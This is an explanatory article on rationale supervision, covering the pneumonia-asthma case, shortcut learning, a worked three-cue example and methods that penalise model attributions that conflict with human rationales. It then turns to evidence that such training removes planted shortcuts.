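# Does training models to be right for human reasons suppress knowledge humans lack?

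## What it means to be right for human reasons

Most machine-learning models learn from examples paired with correct answers, and this training doesn't constrain how they reach those answers. Some training methods also require the model to reach the right answer from the evidence a person would cite for it. That evidence, whether a marked part of the input or a written reason, is called a human rationale, and training on human rationales as well as correct answers is called rationale supervision. Researchers developed it to stop models from relying on coincidental patterns in their training data. But people don't notice everything that bears on a question, so the same training might also lead a model to ignore sound evidence that nobody marked. That loss would matter most to overseers, the people or systems that judge a model's work, when the model knows more than they do.

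### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, described what happened. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted facts about the patient. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case, here a patient who died, above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.)

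The researchers also tried a rule-based system, which was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, so the researchers asked them about the rule. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk on the case, the doctors concluded that the rule was probably a true pattern in the data. Asthmatic patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) added in slides for a later lecture that they also tended to seek care sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

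The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They could have fixed this, for instance by deleting the asthma entry and retraining, but they worried about what else the networks might have learned that nobody could read. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home too. So the team chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had also learned the asthma rule, but a researcher could find the weight responsible and change it. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 9,847 of the 14,199 patients in one of the project's datasets, keeping the rest for testing. They found the asthma pattern again, and also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, which looked suspicious.

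### How a model comes to rely on a feature

A feature is any property of the input that a model can use, such as a patient's age, a patch of pixels or a word. The pneumonia data had 46 of them per patient. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers in small steps to reduce the average training loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct answers. A common loss for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. If a patient died and the model had put the chance of death at 90%, the loss for that patient is about 0.11; if the model had put it at 10%, the loss is 2.3. Asthmatic patients in the data died less often, so predicting a lower risk for them reduces the loss, whether or not a doctor would accept asthma as a reason for the lower risk.

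Training data rarely determine which features a model will use. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of the image, and every moon was in one of the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved, because it had learned to classify them by location. It could also have classified the original pictures by shape, as people do, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

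A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it is later used on. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but fails when conditions change, as location did. No feature predicts the answer under every conceivable change, so a valid feature is one that keeps predicting it under the changes that matter for the model's use. Caruana (2022) considers the unrepaired pneumonia model correct for actuarial purposes but unfit for treatment decisions. An insurer forecasting deaths under present care can use the fact that asthmatic patients die less often, but a hospital can't rely on it to decide who gets that care, because the decision changes the care.

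A feature can also be valid without causing what it predicts. Bell and Wang note that a model might predict tides reasonably well from the brightness of the night. Moonlight doesn't cause tides, but the phase of the moon affects both.

To find out which features a model relies on, researchers compute an attribution, which is a score for how much each part of an input contributed to the output. This is easy for the readable pneumonia model because its prediction is a sum of terms, one for each feature or pair of features, and the term for asthma is negative. A neural network has no such list of terms, and different attribution methods can give different scores for the same prediction.

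### Two conditions in one definition

The phrase "right for the right reasons" has a fairly exact meaning in this field. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) call a model accurate if most of its predictions are correct, and right for the right reasons only if its rules "generalize well and conform to domain experts' knowledge about the problem." Their training method adds a penalty to the loss when the output is sensitive to inputs that people have marked as irrelevant. Their opening example is the asthma case, but they describe the model as predicting hospital readmission, while the original model predicted death.

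In that example the two halves of the definition agree, because the asthma rule fails in the project's intended use and also contradicts what doctors know. Agreement with experts is often a good sign that a rule will generalise, but these are separate conditions, and researchers don't always say which one they care about. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers that discuss "spurious" correlations in machine learning. In 126 of them (44%), a correlation counted as spurious because it would not hold on new data, and in 53 (18%) because a person would not use it. Some papers used both standards, and only 12 relied on the textbook statistical definition, under which a correlation is spurious if it isn't causal.

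Bell and Wang doubt that models should be judged by their resemblance to people when the aim is to outperform people. Geirhos and colleagues concede this point for medicine and safety-critical systems, although they criticise networks for ignoring the shapes that people use to recognise objects.

If the conditions are separate, features fall into four kinds, depending on whether they are valid and whether people notice and would cite them.

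Breathing rate is a valid reason for judging a pneumonia patient's risk, and people cite it. In the readable model, predicted risk rises quickly as the rate climbs from 28 to 60 breaths a minute, well above the normal range.

Research has found that looking away is not a sign of lying, according to *Strong, but Wrong*, a paper on beliefs about deception. Yet in a survey it cites of 2,320 people in 58 countries, 64% named looking away as a sign of lying, more than named any other cue. Police officers, customs officers, prosecutors and judges hold the belief too, according to *Autistic Adults May Be Erroneously Perceived as Deceptive and Lacking Credibility*. A lie detector trained to match their rationales would learn to treat looking away as evidence of lying.

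Photographs of the retina plausibly contain a valid feature that people miss. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) trained a model to tell whether a photograph came from a man or a woman, which retina specialists cannot readily do. The model still worked on photographs taken with a different camera at a London eye hospital, where it was right for 85.4% of eyes without disease at the fovea, the centre of the retina, and 69.4% of eyes with such disease.

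In the opposite case, a model uses a shortcut that people miss. Dartmouth Health reported an experiment in which models predicted from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The models were surprisingly accurate, though no medical reason connects a knee to a dislike of beans. They were exploiting unintended patterns in the data. Other shortcuts are easy for people to see. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a paper on detecting shortcuts in medical images, lists the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung and that models have used as a proxy for the diagnosis. Any radiologist can see the tube, but none would give it as evidence that the lung has collapsed.

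| | People would cite it | People would not cite it |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | Breathing rate as a sign of danger in pneumonia | Whatever distinguishes male from female retinas |
| **Not valid** | Looking away as a sign of lying | Traces in a knee X-ray that "predict" beer drinking; a chest drain |

When rationale supervision works as designed, it keeps the left-hand column and discards the right-hand one, but users want the top row. In both the retina and knee cases, a model does something that no specialist can do, so a person marking the images would have no grounds for treating the two cases differently.

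The asthma rule doesn't fit neatly anywhere in the table. Doctors also use asthma in their reasoning, but they draw the opposite conclusion from it, so marking asthma as a feature to use would not have excluded the dangerous rule.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has to guess a label that is equally likely to be +1 or −1 from three numerical cues. Each cue equals its strength times the label, plus noise drawn independently for each cue from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The first cue, which people see and cite, has strength 1. The second, a valid cue that people don't perceive, also has strength 1. The third is a shortcut that has strength 2 in the training data.

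The best way to combine such cues is to compare how probable the observed values are under each label. For a single cue *x* of strength *m*, the logarithm of that ratio is ½[(*x* + *m*)² − (*x* − *m*)²], which simplifies to 2*mx*. Independent cues add. So the best model on all three computes

*s* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + 2*x*₃

and answers +1 when *s* is positive. When the label is +1, the mean of *s* is 1 + 1 + (2 × 2) = 6. Its variance is 1² + 1² + 2² = 6, so its standard deviation is √6, or about 2.45. The model is right whenever *s* lands above zero, and the chance of that is Φ(6/√6) = Φ(2.45) = 99.3%, where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations above its mean. The case of −1 is a mirror image.

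The model's weights stay fixed when conditions change. If the shortcut becomes pure noise, the mean of *s* falls to 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, the standard deviation is still √6, and accuracy falls to Φ(0.82) = 79.3%. If the shortcut reverses, so that it points to the wrong label as strongly as it once pointed to the right one, the mean is 1 + 1 − 4 = −2 and accuracy is 20.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

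A model restricted to the human cue scores Φ(1) = 84.1%. A model denied only the shortcut uses *x*₁ + *x*₂, which has mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so it scores Φ(1.41) = 92.1%. Changes to the shortcut don't affect either score.

| Model | Training conditions | Shortcut uninformative | Shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three cues | 99.3% | 79.3% | 20.7% |
| Human cue only | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
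| All but the shortcut | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |

An experimenter who trains only the first two models and tests them after the shift will report success, and the gains are real. Holding the model to human reasons added nearly 5 points when the shortcut turned to noise and more than 63 when it reversed. But without the third model, the experimenter can't see that another 8 points were available. The third model is hard to build because someone has to know which of the two cues that people don't cite is the shortcut, and human rationales don't distinguish between them.

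Testing without a shift doesn't isolate the loss of valid evidence either. Under training conditions, the human-cue model scores about 15 points below the unrestricted one. Roughly 7 of those points come from losing the shortcut, as intended, and 8 from losing valid evidence. The experimenter sees only the total and can attribute all of it to the shortcut.

The pneumonia study gives a small, real example of this ambiguity. Medical experts had divided age and other measurements into clinically meaningful ranges, and when Caruana and colleagues trained their model on those ranges instead of the raw numbers, its AUC fell by about 0.01. The lost detail may have included sound physiology as well as patterns like the small jump in the model's predicted risk at age 67, which the researchers suggest could reflect retirement and its effect on access to care. The test patients came from the same study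 as the training patients, so losing either kind of detail could have lowered the AUC.

The size of the loss in the worked example depends on the strength of the unperceived valid cue, which was chosen for convenience. If that strength were 0.5, the human-cue model would lose 2.7 points instead of 8, and if no such cue existed it would lose nothing. The comparison also depends on how severe the shift is, since the unrestricted model stays ahead of the human-cue model until the shortcut's strength has fallen from 2 to about 0.22.

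Researchers hold three views of what rationale supervision does to real models. The first is that human reasons mainly remove shortcuts. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) supports this with evidence that models trained to judge answers drift towards superficial cues when they learn only from final verdicts, and drift less when they also learn from human reasons. The second is that human reasons also remove valid evidence. This worry lies behind the argument in *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) that agreement with human rationales is not an objective measure of a model, since a model may find patterns unknown to people. The third is that the training changes the explanation more than the model. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) found that methods acting directly on attributions raised the average share of attribution on the object people would point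 to by up to 14 percentage points, but raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points.

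## How models are trained toward human reasons

Most rationale supervision works by adding a term to the training loss. People supply rationales for some of the training examples, or write a rule that generates them. At each training step, the software computes the model's attributions for those examples and measures how far they are from the rationales. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, write the total as

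loss = classification loss + λ × explanation loss

The second term is an explanation penalty, and the researcher chooses its weight, λ. After training, the model receives only the input, without rationales, so anything it gained from them has to be in its parameters.

### Penalising input gradients

Ross and colleagues use one of the simplest attributions, the input gradient. This is the rate at which the model's output changes when one input value changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If brightening a pixel a little would change the predicted probabilities a lot, that pixel has a large gradient. Their loss is

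*L* = −Σₙ Σₖ *y*ₙₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (*A*ₙⱼ · ∂/∂*x*ₙⱼ Σₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first part is the ordinary loss for wrong answers. *n* counts training examples and *k* counts possible answers. *y*ₙₖ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, and *ŷ*ₙₖ is the probability the model gives to answer *k*. The last part sums the squares of the model's weights θ, which is a standard way to keep them small.

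The middle part is the explanation penalty. *A* is a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each example and a column for each input value *x*ₙⱼ, such as a pixel. A person enters 1 wherever the value should be irrelevant to the answer. The expression after *A* is the input gradient of the summed log probabilities, and squaring it makes positive and negative sensitivities count equally. Where *A* is 0, the product is 0, so sensitivity to unmarked inputs adds nothing to the penalty.

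One of their test cases is Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner of each image. In the training images, the square's shade is 255 − 25*y* for the digit *y*, so a model can identify the digit from the shade alone. Every 7, for example, has a square of shade 80. In the test images, the shade is random. To mark the square, a person sets 16 of the image's 784 entries in *A* to 1.

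Suppose that, in a simplified training step, a model takes two pixels as input and chooses between two answers. One pixel belongs to the stroke of the digit and the other to the marked corner. Both have the value 1 and a weight of 1, so their weighted sum gives a score of 2. The model converts this score into a probability of 88.1% for the correct answer, and the answer loss is 0.127. With two answers, the gradient in the penalty is (1 − 2*p*) times the pixel's weight, where *p* is the probability of the correct answer. For the corner pixel, the gradient is −0.762, so with λ₁ set to 0.2 the penalty is 0.2 × 0.762² = 0.116.

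Both pixels support the correct answer, so the answer loss alone would raise both weights from 1 to 1.119 with a step size of 1. The penalty lowers both weights, the corner's much more than the stroke's. After one step on the combined loss, the stroke's weight is 1.055 and the corner's is 0.823. The model is still right, with 86.7% confidence, but the corner now supplies 44% of the score instead of half. If training repeats the step, the stroke's weight keeps growing and the corner's keeps shrinking towards zero.

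Because the factor (1 − 2*p*) is zero when the model is exactly undecided, a model with two answers can reduce the penalty by relying less on the corner or by becoming less sure of its answer. GradMask, a related method, avoids this problem by penalising the gradient of the difference between the two answers' scores.

Researchers normally choose λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data, but those data usually contain the same shortcut, so the chosen value may produce a model that exploits it. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the answer loss and the penalty are about equal in size, which meant a value of 1,000 in most of their experiments. They found that being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but if λ₁ is far too high, the answer loss has little effect and the model ends up guessing.

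They could also have rewarded large gradients in relevant places, but they didn't know how large those gradients should be. When a model is far from changing its answer, even a relevant pixel can have a small gradient.

### Forbidding and permitting

The same penalty has different effects depending on how people fill in the table. A forbidding mask penalises the use of particular features and leaves the model free to use all others, while a permitting mask penalises the use of any feature not marked as allowed.

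Ross and colleagues tried both on a set of tiny images, five pixels by five. In one class of images, the four corner pixels were the same colour and the middle three pixels of the top row were all different colours. In the other class, neither was true, so a model could classify every image correctly by either rule. The researchers penalised the model for using the 4 corner pixels when they wanted it to ignore the corners, and for using the other 21 when they wanted it to rely on them. But the second penalty also excludes the top-row rule, which is just as accurate, and anything else that might have been in those 21 pixels.

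So only a permitting mask bans what people failed to mention. In the three-cue example, forbidding the shortcut gives the 92.1% model, and permitting only the human cue gives the 84.1% one. But people can forbid only the shortcuts they know about. To make a permitting mask, they need only give the reasons for the right answer, which they can do without knowing how the model goes wrong. In medical imaging, for instance, an expert may already have outlined the relevant anatomy. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) turns such outlines into permitting masks by penalising gradients everywhere outside them.

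A permitting mask also tends to penalise sensitivity to most of the input. If *A* is all ones, the penalty applies to every input value, and Ross and colleagues note that this can improve generalisation on its own. A mask that penalises 21 of 25 pixels is close to that, so some of its benefit may have little to do with which 4 pixels a person chose.

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, prove a general result about models that leave out relevant features. On data like the training data, the best possible model that uses only some of the relevant features can't have a lower average error than the best possible model that uses all of them. Its error is higher if any omitted feature carries information that the remaining ones lack. This applies when a mask leaves out a valid feature because people didn't perceive it.

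Their own solution is to have a second network draw the masks. It learns to pick out regions that let the classifier recognise the right answer with confidence, and whose removal prevents this. Extra loss terms keep the regions small and smooth. The masks no longer depend on human perception, but a region that contains a shortcut can meet the same test.

### Ranking the parts of a picture

In visual question answering, a model answers written questions about pictures, and it can often do so while hardly using the picture. *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) reports that in one training set, about 40% of questions beginning with "what sport" have the answer "tennis". A model can do well on these questions by always answering "tennis".

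In *Taking a HINT* (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning), Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) penalise a model when it ranks the importance of a picture's parts differently from people. The human data come from an earlier study in which people were given a question and a blurred picture, and sharpened parts of it until they could answer. The resulting attention maps cover only about 6% of the questions.

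An object detector first divides the picture into regions. For each region, HINT divides the average human attention inside it by the sum of the averages inside and outside. If the average is 0.6 inside and 0.2 outside, the region's human importance is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. HINT calculates the region's importance to the model by summing the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to the numbers that describe the region.

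The two kinds of score aren't on the same scale, since human importance lies between 0 and 1 and gradients can have any size. HINT therefore compares only how the two rank parts of the image. Suppose the question is whether a man hit the ball, and people give the bat an importance of 0.75 and the crowd 0.4, while the model's gradients are 0.1 for the bat and 0.5 for the crowd. The model's order is wrong, so this pair adds the difference between the two gradients, 0.4, to the loss. Once the bat's gradient exceeds the crowd's, the pair adds nothing, even if the crowd still has a good deal of influence.

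Many of these models already have an attention mechanism that weights the regions of the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues tried the simpler method of training those weights to match human attention, but it didn't reduce the reliance on common answers, because the layers after the attention mechanism can still produce an answer without using its output. The gradient depends on all the layers between the region and the answer, so the loss adjusts all of them.

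Wu and Mooney relax the ranking, since people's exact order of importance is hard to obtain and probably unnecessary. They start with a set of six objects that is likely to include the important one. They get the set from human attention maps, from the nouns in people's written explanations, or just from the nouns in the question and answer, which requires no extra human work. Their first loss is

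min over *i* in the set of Σ max(*S*ⱼ − *S*ᵢ, 0), summed over all objects *j* outside the set

where *S* is the sensitivity of the correct answer to an object. The loss is zero as soon as one object in the set matters at least as much as every object outside it.

A second loss addresses cases where a model relies on the right object but still gives the wrong answer. For example, bedrooms are common in the training pictures and bathrooms are rare, so a model may answer "bedroom" when it sees a sink. The second loss takes up to five wrong answers that the model scores above the correct one, and reduces their sensitivity to the object that matters most for the correct answer. A sink should then count towards "bathroom" rather than "bedroom". Most explanation penalties constrain only which parts of a picture matter, but this one also constrains which answers those parts support.

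### Comparing importance maps at several scales

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compare whole maps of importance instead of ranked regions. Their human maps come from ClickMe, a game in which a person reveals parts of a picture to a neural network that tries to recognise the object. A pixel's importance is the probability that players click on it. The game has produced maps for 196,499 images. The model's map is its input gradient, and their method, the neural harmonizer, minimises

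λ₁ Σᵢ ‖*z*(*P*ᵢ(model map))⁺ − *z*(*P*ᵢ(human map))⁺‖ + classification loss + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

*P*ᵢ produces the *i*-th in a series of increasingly small and blurry copies of a map. The smaller copies are for comparing broad areas of the picture, and the larger ones are for comparing details. The function *z* subtracts the map's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that only the pattern counts. For example, a four-pixel map with values 0, 0, 0 and 4 and one with values 0, 0, 0 and 40 both become −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. The plus sign then sets negative numbers to zero.

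This permitting mask is fairly lenient. The loss rises if the model gives above-average importance to a spot that players ignored, but differences among the less important pixels don't affect it. Fel and colleagues chose this design so that the extra loss wouldn't interfere with training on large image collections.

### Penalising contributions and activations

A gradient measures the effect of a small change to a feature, which can differ from the feature's contribution to the answer. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) instead penalise contributions, which they calculate with contextual decomposition. For a chosen group of features, such as the pixels in one patch of an image, this technique splits the network's internal numbers, layer by layer, into a part that comes from the group and a part that comes from everything else. The final scores are the sum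 of the group's contribution, β, and the contribution of everything else, γ. The penalty is the absolute difference between β and a target that the researcher sets, usually zero.

They used it on a collection of skin photographs in which about half of the benign lesions, and none of the cancers, appeared next to a coloured patch. A program found the patches automatically by dividing each photograph into segments and picking out those whose colour was far from typical white skin. The researchers then set the target for these segments to zero. This is a forbidding mask, so the model could still use anything in the rest of the image.

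Contextual decomposition can also be used to penalise a model's reliance on combinations of features, or on everything except combinations. In a digit-recognition task where colour was misleading, Rieger and colleagues set the target importance of each individual pixel to zero, so the model had to use the relations between pixels, and therefore shape.

The split into β and γ also has a practical advantage over a penalty on gradients, which requires taking the gradient of a gradient. That is slow and more than doubles the memory needed. The split happens while the network computes its answer, so ordinary training methods can handle it. But it doesn't make the choice of targets any safer. The researchers write that "using wrong or biased explanations will yield a wrong and biased model."

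Viviano and colleagues propose a method that needs no attributions at all. Called ActDiff, for activation difference, it makes a second copy of each training image and shuffles the pixels outside the expert's outline. The network processes both versions, and the loss is

classification loss + λ‖*o*(shuffled image) − *o*(original image)‖

where *o* stands for the activations, the internal numbers at one layer of the network. If the background had no effect on that layer, the two sets of activations are identical and the penalty is zero. Otherwise training weakens whatever carried the background's influence.

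Blacking out the background would have been simpler, but it would have changed the overall brightness of the images and added the same artificial feature to all of them. Shuffling the background's pixels avoids both problems. However, shuffling doesn't change the background's average brightness, so ActDiff wouldn't penalise a model that relied on it.

The researchers also tested an adversarial version. A second network is trained to detect from the activations whether the image was shuffled, and the first network is trained to produce activations that don't reveal this.

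### Marking words

In text, the rationale is usually a set of highlighted words. Most recent language models are transformers, which compute attention weights that determine how much each word draws on the others. A common approach is to train these weights to match the highlights. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) does this for posts that people have labelled as offensive or hateful. A word gets a target of 1 if at least half of the annotators who gave rationales highlighted it, and 0 otherwise. The training penalty is the average squared difference between these targets and the attention weights in one part of the network.

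The attention weights for a post add up to 1, so they can't match the targets exactly when several words are highlighted. If four words are highlighted, the penalty is lowest when each has a weight of 0.25 and every other word has a weight of 0. The targets therefore act as a mask that permits attention only to the highlighted words. An expression that the annotators didn't recognise as hostile has the same target as a neutral word like "the".

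Such a mask is stricter under some measures of distance than others. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) includes two versions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of proportions are. Suppose a text has four words and people highlighted the first two, giving weights of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, while the model's attention is 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. In one direction the divergence is 0.32 bits. In the other it is infinite, because the model gives some weight to words that people didn't highlight. To use the second version, researchers would have to add a small number to the zeros.

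People may also give their reasons in sentences. In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2021), annotators explained why one sentence did or didn't follow from another. For training, the researchers marked each word in the original sentences with a 1 if it also appeared in the explanation, leaving out very common words. This turns the explanation into another mask and discards the annotator's argument.

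Liu and Avci's *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019) gives the clearest example of a forbidding mask for text. A model trained to detect toxic comments had given "I am gay" a 91.5% chance of being toxic, against 8.5% for "I am straight". Liu and Avci listed words for social groups and penalised the model whenever it gave any of them a nonzero attribution. For every other word, they set the target equal to the model's existing attribution, so those words added no penalty.

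Their attributions are integrated gradients, which average the gradient over a series of steps from a neutral input to the actual one, rather than taking it only at the actual input. Multiplying this average by the difference between the two inputs gives attributions that add up to the total change in the model's output. With 50 steps for each example, training took 30 minutes instead of one.

The same loss can also train a model to rely more on chosen features. When training data were scarce, Liu and Avci set a target of 1 for words they knew to be toxic.

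| Method | What the penalty acts on | What happens to features nobody mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | Input gradients | Free under a forbidding mask, penalised under a permitting one |
| Selvaraju and colleagues | Order of gradients across regions | Must rank below the regions people used |
| Wu and Mooney | Sensitivity of answers to objects | Must not outweigh every object in the chosen set |
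| Fel and colleagues | Standardised gradient maps | Penalised if above average in importance |
| Rieger and colleagues, skin images | Contribution of the patches | Free |
| Viviano and colleagues, ActDiff | Activations with and without the background | Penalised if they depend on the layout of the background |
| Eilertsen and colleagues | Attention weights | Target of zero |
| Liu and Avci, group words | Integrated gradients | Free |

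### Soft and hard constraints

All these penalties are soft, meaning a model can still use a penalised feature if it improves the model's answers enough to outweigh the penalty. Ross and colleagues decided against removing the marked inputs altogether because "the entries in *A* may be imprecise even if they are human-provided." If a person marks a useful pixel by mistake, a model trained with a soft penalty may still use it.

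A soft permitting mask preserves some use of valid features that humans don't perceive, but it also preserves some use of shortcuts. In the three-cue example, if the mask reduces the weights of the two uncited cues to a quarter of their original size, the score becomes *x*₁ + 0.25*x*₂ + 0.5*x*₃. The model is then right 97.5% of the time under training conditions. If the shortcut becomes noise, accuracy is 86.2%, slightly better than the 84.1% of a model that uses only the human cue, because the model still uses some of the other valid evidence. But if the shortcut reverses, accuracy falls to 58.6%, because the penalty shrank both uncited weights by the same factor and the shortcut still has twice the weight of the uncited valid cue.

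Ferreira and colleagues describe a stricter alternative. Instead of adding the two losses together, it puts a ceiling on one of them:

minimise the classification loss, subject to explanation loss ≤ *b*

To find a reasonable ceiling, they first trained models on the explanation loss alone to see how low it could go, then set *b* for the training data at about 1.5 times that minimum. Training then works much as before, except that λ rises while the explanation loss is above the ceiling and falls while it is below, a technique called Lagrangian relaxation. With λ fixed at 1, one of their models had an explanation loss of 0.064 on held-out data, twice the achievable minimum of 0.032. With the ceiling, the loss was 0.033. Errors in the rationales matter more under this method because the model can no longer make up for a high explanation loss with better answers.

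A ceiling still constrains only the attributions. The strictest constraint changes the input itself so that the model never sees the forbidden feature. In a control experiment, Viviano and colleagues trained only on images with shuffled backgrounds, and Liu and Avci replaced every word on their list with the same placeholder. Dembinsky and colleagues treat editing the training data according to human rationales as a separate family of methods, which they compare with penalties on attributions.

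*Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the penalty more selective, treating human masks as weak and possibly incomplete guidance. The method divides an image into regions and searches for the set that best supports the model's answer. A set scores highly if the model's confidence is high when it is given only those regions and low when it is given only the rest. If confidence in the correct answer is 0.7 with the set alone and 0.4 with the set removed, the score is 0.7 + (1 − 0.4) = 1.3.

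One penalty applies only if the most important region lies outside the human mask. Another applies to less important regions outside the mask, in proportion to what each adds to the score. The method therefore doesn't penalize background that has no influence on the answer. But a valid feature outside the mask is still penalized if it contributes to the answer, and the penalty grows with its contribution.

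### Where to look and what to see

Almost all of these rationales mark a location, and a location can contain many features. If a radiologist outlines a collapsed lung on an X-ray, the outline may well include part of the chest drain. A model could then use the drain as a shortcut and still satisfy the mask perfectly. The marked area can also contain valid features that people don't perceive. An expert who marks the whole retina as relevant permits whatever distinguishes male from female retinas, without knowing what it is. A permitting mask excludes unperceived features only when they lie outside the marked area.

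Some features have no particular location. Viviano and colleagues built one of their tests from X-rays taken at different sites, chosen so that the site predicted the diagnosis in the training data. If a scanner gives its images a characteristic contrast, that contrast is the same inside and outside the lungs, so no outline can separate it from the anatomy. Colour poses a similar problem. *Right for the Right Concept* (2020) points out that a highlighted area can't show that the model relied on the colour grey, and that people can't use a highlighted area to object to the colour either.

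Fel and colleagues make a related distinction between where people find the important features of an object and how they combine those features into a judgement. The ClickMe maps used in training record only where the features are. Two models could match the maps equally well while one relies on the shape of a dog's face and the other on the texture of its fur.

To constrain the content a model relies on, researchers need a way to represent that content. *Right for the Right Concept* uses models that describe a scene using symbolic concepts, so a person can correct how the model uses a concept across many images at once. *From Hope to Safety* (2023) works with ordinary networks. It looks for a direction in the network's activations that corresponds to an already identified unwanted feature, and penalises the model if moving along that direction changes its answer. This works for features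 that are spread across an image or overlap with valid evidence.

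## The case that human reasons remove shortcuts

Many rules can fit the same training data, but only some of them still work when conditions change. Standard ways of constraining a model, such as keeping its weights small, favour simple rules, and a shortcut may be the simplest. Proponents of training on human reasons therefore argue that knowledge of which rules will keep working has to come from outside the dataset. People have this knowledge because they have seen handwriting, dogs and lungs in other settings, and a rationale is an easy way for them to pass it on.

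Ross and colleagues show that marking a small share of the training images can change which rule a network learns. Their five-by-five images could be classified by either the corners or the top row. Without a penalty, the network learned the corner rule from every random start. With a penalty on using the corners, it learned the other rule. This required marking about 5% of the training images, or only 50 images (0.2%) if every training batch included some marked ones. When the researchers instead penalised the use of every pixel except the corners, the network needed fewer than 100 examples to reach 95% accuracy, rather than almost 10,000.

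Hong and colleagues give a mathematical version of the argument. A model that ignores the background gives nearly the same answer for two pictures of the same object against different backgrounds, while a model that uses the background may not. If a change of setting moves each predicted probability by at most ε, the average loss changes by at most *C*ε, where *C* is 1 divided by the smallest probability the model gives. For example, if the smallest probability is 0.1 and the probabilities change by up to 0.02, the loss can change by at most 0.2.

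This guarantees stability, but a stable model can still be inaccurate. A model that gives every picture the same probabilities meets the guarantee perfectly. In the three-cue example, the model that used only the human cue was less accurate than the one that also used the second valid cue, and no more stable.

### Planted shortcuts

The cleanest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted a shortcut in the training data, marked it, and then tested the model on data where it no longer worked. On ordinary handwritten digits, the network that Ross and colleagues used got 96% of the test images right. In Decoy MNIST, each image has a grey square whose shade reveals the digit in training but is random in testing. The same network scored 99.6% on these training images but only 55% on the test images. Penalizing the network for sensitivity to the squares brought test accuracy back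 to the level of the network trained without decoys. The researchers show this result only in a graph, but it implies about 96%.

Their other test, Iris-Cancer, joins two unrelated datasets. Each of its 100 rows contains 30 measurements from a breast tumour and four measurements of an iris flower. One species of iris always accompanies benign tumours and another always accompanies malignant ones, so the flower measurements can be used to predict the diagnosis. Across 350 random training-test splits, accuracy averaged 92%. When the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test rows, accuracy fell to 81%. After they penalised the network for relying on those measurements in training, it did almost equally well with and without them.

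These shortcuts were easy to mark because a program had put each square in its corner and could list its pixels, and the flower measurements were in the same four columns of every row. With real data, people may suspect a shortcut without knowing where it is, or may not suspect one at all.

Ross and colleagues also trained networks without human marks, and the result complicates the case for human knowledge. They trained a network, found the inputs it was most sensitive to, and trained again with a penalty for relying on those inputs. On Decoy MNIST, one round of this restored normal accuracy, although nobody had told the network about the squares. An automatic search can therefore find a rule that holds up on new data, but it doesn't show which of its rules will. By the last round, some of the networks had gone back to using the squares. The researchers suggest that an expert inspect the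 resulting models and choose among them, which is less work than marking thousands of examples but still essential.

### Eighty-four image networks

ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, has no planted shortcut. In 2022 Fel and colleagues used it to measure how far image networks already agreed with people about which parts of a picture matter. They compared 84 networks with human maps from the ClickMe game. For each photograph, they ranked the pixels by importance to the network and to people, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. People don't agree perfectly with one another either (their correlation was 0.66), so the researchers expressed each network's score as a share of that figure.

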